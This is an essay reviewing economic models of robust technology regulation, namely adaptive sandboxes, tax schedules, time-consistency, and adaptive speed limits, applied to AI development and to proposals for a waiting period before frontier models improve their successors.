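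The 2025 version leaves revenue out of the regulator's payoff, so the fee has no purpose, and one that is too high could stop a useful project from starting. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fee is useful if the regulator values revenue, but the regulator then has to know the developer's payoff to set both the fee and the limit.

### Why the limit ignores the developer's confidence

A developer that reaches the limit has to stop, even if it has become very confident that the technology is beneficial. The table shows how confident of this society and the developer in the example need to be before they would go past each level. The last column adds a linear tax of 0.25 per step.

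| Level | Society | Developer, no tax | Developer, tax of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 89% | 80% | 85% |

At level 2, a developer that is 95% confident has strong optimism, meaning society would also continue if it had the same evidence. A developer that is 70% confident has weak optimism, meaning it would continue if allowed, but society would not. Both would claim to be 95% confident if the regulator asked. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can't improve the guarantee by asking for reports or by choosing the limit at random, because in the worst case the developer has no extra information to report.

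### How a little learning can make things worse

Suppose there is no regulation and the highest possible level is L = 4. A developer that learns nothing stops at 1, and society breaks even on average.

Now suppose that the developer receives no news before level 1, but that a harmful technology may reveal itself at any point after that. A beneficial technology never produces bad news. A harmful project survives to level l without bad news with a chance of 1/l, so half of the harmful projects are still going at level 2 and a quarter reach level 4. By Bayes' rule, a developer that has reached level l without bad news puts the chance that the technology is beneficial at

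1/(1 + 1/l) = l/(l + 1).

This is exactly the confidence it needs to continue, so it goes on until it receives bad news or reaches level L.

A beneficial technology always reaches L. A harmful one stops at some point between 1 and L, or at L itself. The probability density of stopping at level l is 1/l² and the harm there is l², so the levels between 1 and L contribute L − 1 to the average harm. The remaining 1/L of harmful projects reach the top and do harm of L², which contributes another L. At even odds, society's expected payoff is therefore

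L/2 − (2L − 1)/2 = (1 − L)/2.

At L = 4 this is −1.5, compared with 0 if the developer had learned nothing. The developer's expected payoff is 0.25, the same as if it had stopped at 1, so it gains nothing from any step past 1 or from the chance to learn more. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a developer would therefore behave the same way even if it expected to learn nothing from further work, so society is not protected when developers expect little from future tests.

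Their Theorem 4 shows that this pattern is the worst possible for society when the regulator does not learn and the developer's after-tax payoff is still an increasing convex function of society's payoff. Bad news arrives just fast enough to keep the developer willing to continue. Beneficial projects always continue to the end, while harmful ones go as far as they can without the developer wanting to stop. The example without regulation meets these conditions, so −1.5 is the lowest payoff that any learning process could give society at L = 4.

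A linear tax of 0.25 makes the developer stop at 0.5 if it learns nothing, which is the right level. But as the table shows, the tax doesn't sufficiently raise the confidence the developer needs at higher levels. If a harmful project survives to level l with a chance of 0.75/(l + 0.25) from level 0.5 onwards, the developer again continues until it receives bad news. About 18% of harmful projects reach level 4, and society gets about −0.42. This loss grows without bound as L increases. The taxed developer's payoff does not meet the condition in the theorem, so −0.42 may not be the worst possible outcome.

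### A rising tax in the same example

Kaplow and Shavell's schedule, in which the marginal tax rises with expected marginal harm, does much better than a linear tax here. At even odds, the expected harm the developer does not bear is l²/4, so the total tax would also be l²/4 and the marginal tax would be l/2. A developer that learns nothing stops at 0.5. A more confident developer goes further, but never past 2, where the marginal tax equals the whole gain from another step.

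This tax gives the same guarantee as the sandbox if the regulator knows the developer's payoff. If the technology is harmful, society's payoff is exactly 4/3 of the developer's after-tax payoff. If it is beneficial, society's payoff is at least 4/3 of the developer's minus 1/12. The developer can always secure an expected payoff of 0.125 by stopping at 0.5. Society's expected payoff is therefore at least 4/3 × 0.125 − 1/24 = 0.125, whatever the developer learns.

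The next table shows society's expected payoff at L = 4. In the middle column, bad news arrives just fast enough for the developer to continue under each rule.

| Rule | Developer learns nothing | Bad news keeps pace with the developer's threshold | Developer learns the truth at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Linear tax of 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.42 | 2 |
| Rising tax of l²/4 in total | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
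| Limit at 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The rising tax does at least as well as the limit in every column, but the regulator can set the limit without knowing how much of the harm the developer bears. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm instead of half, the same rising tax lets the developer go to 0.83 even if it learns nothing, and society gets only 0.07. The limit still gives 0.125. A government that understands a developer's finances well could therefore reasonably prefer a rising tax, but the case for a limit is stronger if it doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the sandbox as the extreme case of a tax that rises more and more sharply.

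### How likely is weak optimism?

The general pattern is plausible for technologies that could cause rare and sudden disasters, because each step without a disaster is some evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast this with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's view that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. In their model, learning from experience is not enough to protect society without a strict limit.

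They also suggest that weak optimism would explain why some AI scientists warn about the dangers of powerful systems but keep building them. This is weak evidence, because competition or a different attitude to risk could explain the same behaviour.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how quickly bad news arrives. If a harmful project survived to level l with a chance of 1/l² instead of 1/l, society would get about +0.11 at L = 4 with no rule, almost as much as the sandbox guarantees. By level 4 the developer would be 94% confident that the project was harmless, which is more than society requires. The loss is largest when warnings are frequent enough that their absence reassures the developer, but too rare to catch most harmful projects early. Nobody knows whether warnings in AI development follow this pattern.

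The second part of Theorem 4 covers a regulator that does not know the developer's preferences either. If there is no hard limit, the guarantee then falls without bound as the highest possible level rises, provided that the harm at that level grows faster than the benefit. This result does not depend on learning, because the proof uses a developer so tolerant of risk that it goes almost to the highest level on the starting odds alone. In the example, an unregulated developer that bore less than an eighth of the harm would go straight to level 4, and society would get −6.

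Koh and Sanguanmoo also give an example in which a small difference in attitudes to risk matters. People's consumption grows exponentially with the technology level if the technology is beneficial and shrinks at the same rate if it is harmful. They measure each side's dislike of risk with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is higher for people who are less willing to gamble. Society's coefficient is 2. If the developer's is 1.6, society's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 as the highest possible technology level increases. If it is 1.4, the payoff falls without bound. The threshold is 1.5, and a regulator could hardly measure a company's attitude to risk precisely enough to know which side of it the company was on.

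### Is the sandbox too cautious?

A rule designed for the worst case may give up too much in more likely ones. Suppose the regulator thinks the developer will either learn the truth at the start or follow the weak optimism process. The table shows that with no rule, society would get 2 in the first case and −1.5 in the second. With the limit, it would get 0.25 and 0.125. Having no rule is therefore better on average if the developer has more than a 48% chance of learning the truth at the start. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) makes the more general point that regulation can cause harm as well as reduce risk.

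Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that robustness is often a poor guide to policy, but argue that relying on it does little harm in this case. If the regulator learns quickly, it can soon move the limit close to the right level, so even a perfectly informed regulator would do only slightly better. If it learns slowly, any rule without a hard limit is vulnerable to weak optimism. They also show that a regulator with sufficiently wide uncertainty about the developer should set a hard limit even if it maximizes its average payoff and ignores the worst case.

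The argument about fast learning is convincing, but the one about slow learning is less complete. It shows that there should be a limit, but not that the limit should be as low as the sandbox's. A regulator that cared about averages might choose a much higher one. If the regulator knew exactly how the developer learned, the best rule could be a tax with no hard limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo note that such a tax would be sensitive to the details of the learning process, which a regulator is unlikely to know.

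The loss from a fixed limit is largest when the developer has good private evidence. If the developer in the example knows that the technology is beneficial, society would gain 4 from letting it continue to the top, but the fixed limit allows only 0.5. The adaptive sandbox can reduce this loss because the regulator raises the limit when it sees good evidence itself. The developer therefore has to turn what it knows into evidence the regulator can check.

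The model assumes that the regulator's information doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. In practice, a company would want to publish successful tests and withhold failed ones, and a regulator that took the published results at face value would raise the limit too far. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend the safeguards that drug regulators use, including compulsory reporting of trials, analysis plans that companies file before they see the results, and checks for fraud.

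### What a competent regulator has to do

Drug trials are the closest match to the sandbox. A company tests a drug on more people in each phase and can stop at any time, and the regulator decides whether the next phase may begin. Koh and Sanguanmoo call such technologies transparently learnable, because standard experiments show how well they work and how safe they are. They consider AI much more opaque. Tests of today's models may reveal little about whether later ones will be safe, so a regulator may learn almost nothing from watching development. They suggest that the regulator fund its own research, but leave open how much to spend and which evidence to look for.

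Like the approval rule, the sandbox depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. If the regulator in the example puts the chance that the technology is beneficial at 50% when the evidence supports 90%, it stops the developer at level 0.5. Society then gets about 0.43 on average, when it could have had 2 at the highest level. If the regulator puts the chance at 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, it allows development up to level 4. A developer that shared this belief would develop up to that limit, and society would get −6 on average.

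An error in the developer's starting estimate matters less if the estimate is too optimistic. An overly optimistic developer stops even later than the model assumes, so if it does stop early, society would still want to stop on the same evidence. An upper limit doesn't help if the estimate is too pessimistic.

Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that regulators can set limits too strictly or too loosely, and that the paper's results concern the form of the rule, not the right level for the limit. They also prove that the regulator never has a reason to abandon the sandbox halfway through. This proof answers the worry that a regulator would drop the rule under pressure, but only if the regulator shares society's interests and understands the evidence.

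Governments already run supervised testing schemes called sandboxes, but Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) finds little evidence on whether they are good policy. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the EU's 27 member states had one running for AI in May 2026, when EU negotiators provisionally agreed to give the others another year.

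## Why a schedule should be simple and regular

The adaptive sandbox is one of infinitely many schedules that give society the best possible guarantee. Some others pay the developer to go further, and some alternate between charging and paying. The 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* showed that a schedule with the best guarantee can be simple. In the 2025 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo also explain why a regulator should prefer the simple one.

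### Which schedules share the best guarantee

Let l* be the level at which the regulator would stop if it controlled development directly. Proposition 1 of the 2025 version is that a schedule T has the best guarantee, over everything the developer might learn or prefer, exactly when

T(l) = ∞ for every l above l*, and T(l) ≥ T(l*) for every l up to l*.

The developer therefore faces a hard limit at l* but can reach it without penalty. The regulator may charge the developer more for stopping early than for reaching the limit, but never less.

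The earlier example shows why the option matters. The technology produces a gain of l for society if it is beneficial and a loss of l² if it is harmful, with even odds, so the limit is 0.5 and the guarantee is 0.125. Suppose the regulator adds a tax of 0.25 per unit inside the limit. A developer that already bears all the harm, and learns nothing, would choose the socially best level of 0.5 without the tax. With the tax it stops at 0.25, and society's expected gain falls from 0.125 to 0.094. A developer that bears only half the harm would still go to 0.5 with the tax, so the tax would do no damage if the regulator knew it faced that developer.

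A subsidy inside the limit passes the test in Proposition 1, because the developer is best off financially at the limit. Under Proposition 1 alone, the regulator could therefore pay for progress, or charge for stopping at some levels and not at others.

### What makes a schedule regular

Koh and Sanguanmoo narrow the choice to schedules they call regular, in which the total tax changes direction at most once. The tax can rise and then fall (single-peaked), fall and then rise (single-dipped), or move in one direction throughout. It may also stay flat for a while.

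| Schedule | Total tax as the level rises | Regular? |
|---|---|---|
| Rising tax | Rises throughout | Yes |
| Tax that turns into a subsidy | Rises, then falls | Yes |
| Quota | Stays at zero, then jumps to infinity | Yes |
| Oscillating schedule | Rises, falls and rises again | No |

The definition depends on whether the total tax rises or falls from one level to the next, not on whether it is positive or negative. A developer that owes 5 at one level and 3 at the next saves 2 by advancing, so the regulator is rewarding progress even though it collects money at both levels.

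Regularity and Proposition 1 together rule out any increase in the total tax below the limit. Stopping early can never be cheaper, so if the total tax rose, it would have to fall again before the limit and then jump to infinity. This pattern of a rise, a fall and another rise would violate regularity. In a schedule that is both regular and robust, every step up to the limit is therefore either free or subsidised.

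### Why free steps are better than subsidised ones

One schedule dominates another if society does at least as well under the first, whatever the developer learns and prefers, and strictly better in at least one case. By Theorem 2, no schedule of any kind dominates the sandbox, and the sandbox dominates every other schedule that is both regular and robust.

The proof of the second claim compares what one developer does under the two schedules, given the same evidence. With a subsidy, the developer goes at least as far as it would in the sandbox. But when a developer stops inside the sandbox, society would also want to stop on the same evidence, so society cannot gain if the subsidy makes the developer go further.

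Suppose the developer bears half the harm and learns at level 0.25 that the technology is harmful. Without a subsidy, the developer stops, and society loses 0.0625. With a subsidy of 0.6 per unit, the developer gains more from continuing than it loses from its share of the extra harm, so it continues to the limit and society loses 0.25. If the developer always learns the truth at level 0.25, society's expected payoff is 0.219 in the sandbox and 0.125 with the subsidy. The guarantee still holds, but society loses the whole benefit of the developer's evidence.

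Koh and Sanguanmoo connect this result to Allen's criticism that regulators running financial sandboxes became sponsors of the products they had selected and helped harmful ones, such as predatory loans, to spread. They interpret this support as a subsidy inside the limit, which made companies less willing to stop after bad news. This reading of Allen's account is plausible, but it does not test the theorem, because the regulators may also have set the limits badly.

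The case against subsidies depends on an assumption in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model that developers are at least as willing as society to take risks. Economists usually defend research subsidies on the ground that inventors receive only part of the benefit of their work, which can make them less willing than society to take risks. A developer that received half the gain and bore all the harm would stop at 0.25 without a subsidy, and a subsidy of 0.25 per unit would raise that to the right level, 0.5.

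Theorem 2 also does not rank the sandbox against schedules that are regular but not robust, such as the rising tax of l²/4 in the earlier comparison.

### The practical case for simplicity

Koh and Sanguanmoo defend regularity partly on practical grounds. They cite the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who argued in 2011 that economists should recommend only taxes that are "not too complex". Diamond and Saez were writing about income tax, but Koh and Sanguanmoo think the condition applies equally to taxes on research and deployment.

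Regularity is a loose version of this condition. An income tax that subsidises the first earnings and then taxes later ones at a dozen rising rates is regular, because the total tax falls and then rises. A schedule with a single charge in the middle can be written in one line and still be irregular. The practical arguments for simplicity therefore support the sandbox more strongly than they support regularity in general.

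Ease of administration also favours taxes in some ways and quotas in others. Faivre and Cen note that companies already know how to file and pay taxes, and that governments already know how to assess, audit and enforce them. An AI tax could therefore start sooner than a new oversight programme, and small companies might not need extra compliance staff. But a tax on every unit requires accurate measurement at every level, while a quota requires the regulator to establish only whether a developer has passed one level. An oscillating schedule is the hardest to run, because a small measurement error near a turning point can change a subsidy into a tax.

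Turning points also give developers more opportunities to cheat. If a regulator charges developers that stop between two levels but not those that stop at either end, a developer in the middle could avoid the charge by slightly under-reporting its progress or by relabelling ordinary work as progress. In the sandbox, a false report helps only a developer that wants to pass the limit. An ordinary rising tax is also regular, but it rewards under-reporting at every level because developers that report less progress pay less tax.

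A developer also has to predict what it will owe before it commits to a project. In the sandbox it needs to predict only the limit, but the regulator changes the limit as its evidence changes. Even a simple rule can therefore be hard to plan around unless the regulator announces in advance which test results would change the limit, and by how much.

### What a regulator gives up

These arguments don't prove that an irregular schedule must be worse for society. In the running example, suppose the regulator charges 0.1 to any developer that stops strictly between levels 0.25 and 0.5, and nothing to one that stops at 0.25 or earlier, or at exactly 0.5. The total tax goes from 0 to 0.1, back to 0, and then to infinity above the limit. This irregular schedule still meets both conditions in Proposition 1, so it has the same guarantee as the sandbox.

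The charge helps when the developer gets moderately bad news at level 0.25. Suppose the technology fails a private test there that is right three times out of four. The developer now puts the chance that the technology is beneficial at 25%. In the sandbox, the developer would go on to level 0.33, where society only breaks even. The charge makes the developer stop at 0.25, where society expects to gain 0.016.

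The same charge does damage when the bad news comes later. In the sandbox, a developer that learns at level 0.4 that the technology is harmful would stop there. With the charge, it would have to pay 0.1 to stop but would suffer only 0.045 of extra harm by going on to the limit, so it goes on. Society loses 0.25 instead of 0.16.

The table shows society's expected payoff before anyone knows what the developer will find. Every schedule has a hard limit at 0.5, and the developer bears half the harm except in the first column of results.

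| Schedule inside the limit | Bears all the harm, learns nothing | Learns the truth at 0.25 | Learns the truth at 0.4 | Runs the imperfect test at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax (sandbox) | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.170 | 0.156 |
| Subsidy of 0.6 per unit | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Tax of 0.25 per unit | 0.094 | 0.219 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Charge of 0.1 for stopping between 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.164 |

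The irregular charge does slightly better than the sandbox in one case and much worse in another. A regulator that knew when the developer would receive its news could time the charge well, but a robust schedule is meant for a regulator that lacks such knowledge. Requiring a regular schedule therefore rules out some schedules that would do better, though an ill-informed regulator could rarely identify them.

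### Reaching the same rule through time-consistency

Koh and Sanguanmoo also derive the sandbox without assuming regularity. They call a schedule time-consistent if, at every level development might reach, no replacement would do at least as well for every developer the regulator might still be facing and better for some. They prove in Theorem 3 that the sandbox is time-consistent. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, it is also the only robust schedule that is time-consistent.

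The reason depends on what the regulator learns from the developer's behaviour:

- If the developer stops before the limit, the regulator can infer that society would also want to stop on the developer's evidence. It has no reason to offer better terms for going on.
- If the developer continues below the limit, the regulator can rule out only a few possibilities, such as that the developer has found conclusive evidence of harm. Too many others remain for any replacement to be better in all of them.
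- If the developer reaches the limit, it may be only weakly optimistic. The regulator therefore can't be sure that raising the limit would help.

Unlike the sandbox, a tax inside the limit would tempt the regulator to grant waivers. If a tax of 0.25 per unit makes the developer that bears all the harm stop at 0.25, the regulator would like to waive the tax on the remaining steps. A developer that expects this may stop early to get the waiver, just as a shop's customers may wait to buy if they expect a sale.

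The proof that no other robust schedule is time-consistent works backwards from the limit. Suppose technology in the example advances in steps of 0.125, so the irregular charge applies only to a developer that stops at 0.375. Once a developer has reached that level, the charge can no longer discourage it from setting out and can only push a developer with bad news to continue to 0.5, so the regulator would do better to waive it. A developer at 0.25 that foresees the waiver ignores the charge, and the schedule becomes the sandbox. With more levels, the same argument removes the charges one at a time, starting with the one nearest the limit. The proof does not need to assume regularity, because a schedule cannot oscillate when only one step remains.

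The restriction to a finite number of levels matters little in practice, because regulators count users or computations in whole units. The assumption that the regulator can reconsider at every level is stronger. A charge written into a statute that takes years to amend may still be in force when the developer reaches it. Theorem 3 is therefore most relevant to an agency that can change its rules quickly, which an adaptive limit also requires.

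Koh and Sanguanmoo call their version of time-consistency quite weak, and it does not remove every temptation to change the rule. Suppose a regulator is 80% sure that the developer learned the truth by level 0.25, and believes it otherwise learned nothing. All beneficial projects reach the limit, but only a fifth of harmful ones do. When the developer reaches the limit, the regulator would put the chance that the technology is beneficial at 83%, and on that estimate society should go on to level 2.5. A regulator that cares only about the average outcome would therefore want to raise the limit at once. The regulator avoids this temptation only if it remains unwilling to guess how developers learn.

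### Crowding at the limit

*Bunching* (Kleven 2016) distinguishes two kinds of abrupt change in a tax schedule. At a kink, the marginal tax rate changes, and at a notch, the total tax owed jumps. A hard limit is the most extreme kind of notch. Both kinks and notches give people and companies an incentive to cluster at the threshold.

The sandbox is meant to make developers crowd at the limit, because society wants any developer willing to go further to stop there. But a developer may not control its level exactly. A company may discover how capable a model is only after training it, so if passing the limit is forbidden, it has to leave a margin for error. In the running example, a developer that might overshoot by 0.1 would aim for 0.4, and society would get 0.12 instead of 0.125. The loss is small because the limit is at society's best level, and small departures from that level make little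 difference. The loss would be larger if the regulator had set the limit too low.

A threshold can also slow companies' growth long before they reach it. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studied a Finnish rule in force from 1973 to 2009. Companies whose annual capital depreciation exceeded €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than companies just below that level. The rule reduced the number of companies above the threshold by about 18%, and the shortfall extended to companies at more than eight times the threshold. It also reduced employment, capital and value added by about 10% at the companies it affected. The paper's forecast, built only from data before the rule was abolished, closely matched the distribution of company sizes afterwards.

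The effects spread because a company that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base. In the simplest version of their model, a small company becomes large with probability q each year, and a large one becomes small with probability h. The long-run share of large companies is q/(q + h). If the threshold deters a fraction p of the companies that would have grown, the share falls to

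(1 − p)q/[(1 − p)q + h].

If q and h are both 10%, half of all companies would be large if there were no threshold. If the threshold deters a third of the companies that would have grown, that share falls to 40%.

The Finnish result is a warning about thresholds that add a cost, but it applies less directly to the sandbox. The Finnish companies could cross their threshold by paying more, and their growth was not dangerous, whereas the sandbox forbids every developer from passing the limit in order to prevent dangerous growth. The warning matters more if the regulator later raises the limit, because a developer that had slowed down well below the old limit would then be further behind than the regulator intended, even if the evidence had become reassuring.

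A finite jump in the tax is particularly hard to set correctly. Consider again the developer whose marginal gain at level l is 10 − l, and suppose it owes a fixed charge as soon as it passes level 6. Going from level 6 to level 10 is worth 8 to the developer, so a charge of 7 does not restrain it at all, while a charge of 9 keeps it at level 6. Although this schedule is regular, since the total tax rises only once, a small error in estimating the developer's gains can still change its choice by four levels.

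A tax that rises steeply just below a hard cap, as felipecalerof proposes, would replace part of the jump with a gradual increase. By Proposition 1, it would also give up the best guarantee. People do not always read gradual schedules correctly, either. *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines American tax records for people who worked while claiming Social Security pensions. In 2019, claimants under 66 lost one dollar of current benefits for every two dollars they earned above $17,640. Earning slightly more than the threshold raised their later benefits, so many had good reason to stop just above it. Nearly all of those whose earnings clustered near the threshold stopped just below it instead.

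Gelber and colleagues conclude that some claimants mistook a kink for a notch, believing the higher rate applied to all their earnings. An AI company with a tax department is less likely to make this mistake than a pensioner with a part-time job. The risk of misreading is therefore a stronger reason to keep rules simple when they cover many small developers rather than a few large ones.

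## A cap on how fast capability may rise

The adaptive sandbox limits how far development may go but not how fast, so a developer may reach the limit in a week or in ten years. It also assumes that the regulator learns only as development advances. But evidence also arrives while development is paused, because researchers design better tests and products already in use reveal their side effects. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo add time to their earlier model. They find that society gets the best guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap that rises over time as the evidence allows.

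### Two ways to learn

Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, which comes from taking the technology further, from learning by waiting, which comes with time while the technology stays at a fixed level. Learning by doing is risky because the level cannot fall again if the news is bad, while learning by waiting delays the gains if the news is good. Society learns only by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and only by doing in Gans's model and the original sandbox.

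In the new model, the developer chooses a level at each date, which can't be lower than the previous one. Society and the developer both receive a payoff at every date, so a harmful technology keeps doing harm as long as it remains in place. The two kinds of learning can also affect each other. For example, an odd behavior in a small AI model may seem harmless until its consequences appear in a larger model.

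In this simplified model, what people know depends on the technology's level and the date, but not on how long the technology has been at that level. A company that jumps to a new level today knows as much as one that has been there for a year. The model can therefore represent waiting for outside researchers to make discoveries, but not waiting to see a side effect that appears only after a year of use.

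### The value of keeping the option to stop

Under an adaptive speed limit, the developer pays nothing at date t if its capability level is at or below that date's cap, and it cannot pay to exceed the cap. The regulator sets the caps by working out what level it would choose at each date if it controlled development itself.

The running example now has two periods, and society gives the second a weight of 0.9. The technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Society gets l in each period if it is beneficial and −l² if it is harmful. If no news is coming, the best cap in both periods is 0.5, as before.

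Now suppose everyone will know the truth when the second period begins. A beneficial technology will then go to the highest possible level, wherever it stood in the first period. A harmful one will stay where it is, because nobody can take it back. An extra unit in the first period therefore brings its gain once, but its harm counts 1.9 times. Leaving out the later gains, which don't depend on the first-period level, society's expected payoff is

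l/2 − 1.9l²/2,

which is highest at l = 1/(2 × 1.9), or about 0.26. The regulator roughly halves the first cap to keep open the option of stopping at a low level. The developer can still take the missing steps later if the news is good. If the harm would last for ten periods instead of two, the first cap would be only 0.08.

If the truth becomes known with probability q, the best first cap is 1/(2(1 + 0.9q)). The last column of the table shows how much better this cap does, on average, than a first cap of 0.5.

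| Chance of knowing the truth by the second period | First-period cap | Gain over a first cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.053 |

If the second period begins without news, the cap rises to 0.5 anyway, because there is no further news to wait for. The regulator therefore has to judge what it is likely to learn as well as how dangerous the technology is. Society loses 0.028 if the regulator sets a cap of 0.26 in expectation of news and none comes, and 0.053 if it expects no news, sets the cap at 0.5 and news then arrives.

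Raising capability further is sometimes the better way to learn. Suppose the highest possible level is 4 and a test at level 1 would reveal in the first period whether the technology is beneficial. Going straight to level 1 is worth 2.85 to society, compared with 1.87 for waiting at level 0.26, because a beneficial technology reaches the top level one period sooner. If the test is possible only at level 2, the expected harm from reaching that level cancels the whole expected gain, and waiting is better.

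Koh and Sanguanmoo think that learning by doing has served AI well so far. To them, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught researchers a great deal. This is fairly weak evidence, because continuing the experiments could have been dangerous and still turned out well.

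### Why the cap gives the best guarantee

The first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is robust, whatever the developer learns or prefers. As with the sandbox, no schedule can guarantee society a higher payoff than direct control by the regulator, and society gets exactly that payoff if the developer always goes as far as the cap allows. The proof must still show that society does no worse when the developer goes more slowly.

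This is harder to prove once dates are added. In the sandbox, a developer stops early because it thinks further steps are not worth taking. With dates, it may think a step is worth taking today but still wait in case bad news arrives tomorrow. Society then gives up today's gain for an option, and the developer decides how to use it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo apply the sandbox argument again to a single date. If the developer prefers a lower level to a higher one by some amount, society prefers the lower level by at least 1/k times that amount, where k is the same slope as before.

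They then prove the same inequality for everything that happens afterwards, working backwards from the last date. The proof relies on the fact that paths from different starting points do not cross. A developer that begins a date at a higher level never ends it below the level it would have reached from a lower start. They can therefore compare a lower path with a higher one, date by date.

The last step adds today's payoff to the value of what follows. If the developer chooses a level below the cap, that level's total value to the developer must be at least as high as the cap's. The two inequalities imply that the same is true for society.

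Suppose the regulator expects no news and sets both caps at 0.5, but the developer knows that it will learn the truth in the second period. A developer that bears three quarters of the harm stops at 0.35 in the first period. Society's expected payoff is then 0.28, compared with 0.24 if the developer had gone to the cap. The usual developer, which bears half the harm, would prefer 0.53, so it goes to the cap and society's expected payoff is 0.24.

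Developers' impatience is a further reason for a cap. The model assumes that the developer is as patient as society, but a company under pressure from investors is probably less patient. If the truth will be known in the second period, a company that bears all the harm but cares only about the first period would raise capability to 0.5 instead of 0.26.

### Charges for delay

The second theorem applies when the number of technology levels is finite. In that case, the speed limit is the only robust schedule that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has reason to replace it. This holds even when schedules can depend on the developer's whole history.

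Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that their earlier conditions for a robust schedule, a hard limit and no penalty for reaching it, must now hold from each point onwards. A robust schedule can therefore penalise delay but not progress. For example, a licence that lapses unless the developer uses it in full would penalise delay.

Such a charge pushes a developer with private bad news towards the cap. As in the earlier proof, we remove the charges one at a time, but now we work from the last date to the first and, within each date, from the highest level to the lowest. This leaves only the speed limit and fixed payments that do not affect behaviour.

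The speed limit caps the level of capability at each date, not the size of each increase, so a developer that holds back can catch up later if the evidence still supports the cap. This encourages caution, because under a strict limit on each year's increase, a developer that paused over a false alarm would never catch up. However, the second theorem requires the regulator to recalculate the cap from the level the developer has reached, so the developer can't count on keeping unused room under the cap after bad news.

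### Time to make the technology safer

Waiting can also give people time to reduce the harm, for example by passing laws or improving safety methods. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by assuming that a harmful technology may become beneficial, with some probability, as time passes. The probability is the same or lower at higher levels, because harm from a widely used technology is harder to fix. They state that both theorems still hold if the regulator accounts for this when setting the caps.

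In the example, suppose no news is coming, but a harmful technology has a 50% chance of becoming safe by the second period. The regulator can't tell whether this has happened, but the probability it assigns to the technology being beneficial rises to 75%. The first cap stays at 0.5 and the second rises to 1.5. The chance of a fix is therefore not in itself a reason to start more slowly, but it becomes one if a higher first-period level makes the fix less likely. If the 50% chance falls by 2.5 percentage points for every 0.1 of first-period level, the first cap drops to 0.13 and the second is about 1.4.

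### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what the speed limit should be and who should set it. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It sets out five principles for legislation on the most advanced models. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

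Under the main clause, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, notes that it exempts safety and security work.

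The proposal has several features of an adaptive speed limit. It is a prohibition, so a company can't pay to skip the wait, and it puts no charge on what remains allowed. The agency can adapt it to new evidence. The delay gives researchers time to study the new model. It also gives safeguards time to catch up, a central argument of Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Learning by doing can continue during the wait, because the clause restricts only one use of the model.

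But the wait does not limit how capable a model may become. A company could make one very large jump, wait 60 days and make another. The wait also ends on a fixed date unless the agency intervenes, whereas the cap in the theory does not rise if the evidence is bad. Another of Amodei's principles is closer to that cap. According to Parekh, it would block training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The waiting period gives a regulator time to find a problem, but the regulator needs a power like this one to act on it.

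The words "significantly greater" also create a measurement problem. A company that improved its model through many small updates might argue that none was large enough to start the clock.

### Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The main criticism of the waiting period is that it is too short. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes the idea but expects only a modest delay. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small, and estimates a median delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and between three and a half and five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. If the wait stayed at 14 days throughout, the delays would be about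 two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The 60-day wait causes a total delay of more than 60 days because it applies to one model after another, but the delay is still short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

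Evidence from Anthropic makes the waiting period's small effect more plausible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, even a permanent ban on all such help would roughly halve the pace. The waiting period would slow progress much less, because it removes only the newest model's advantage over the previous one. Its effect would grow if each new model sped up research by more than the one before.

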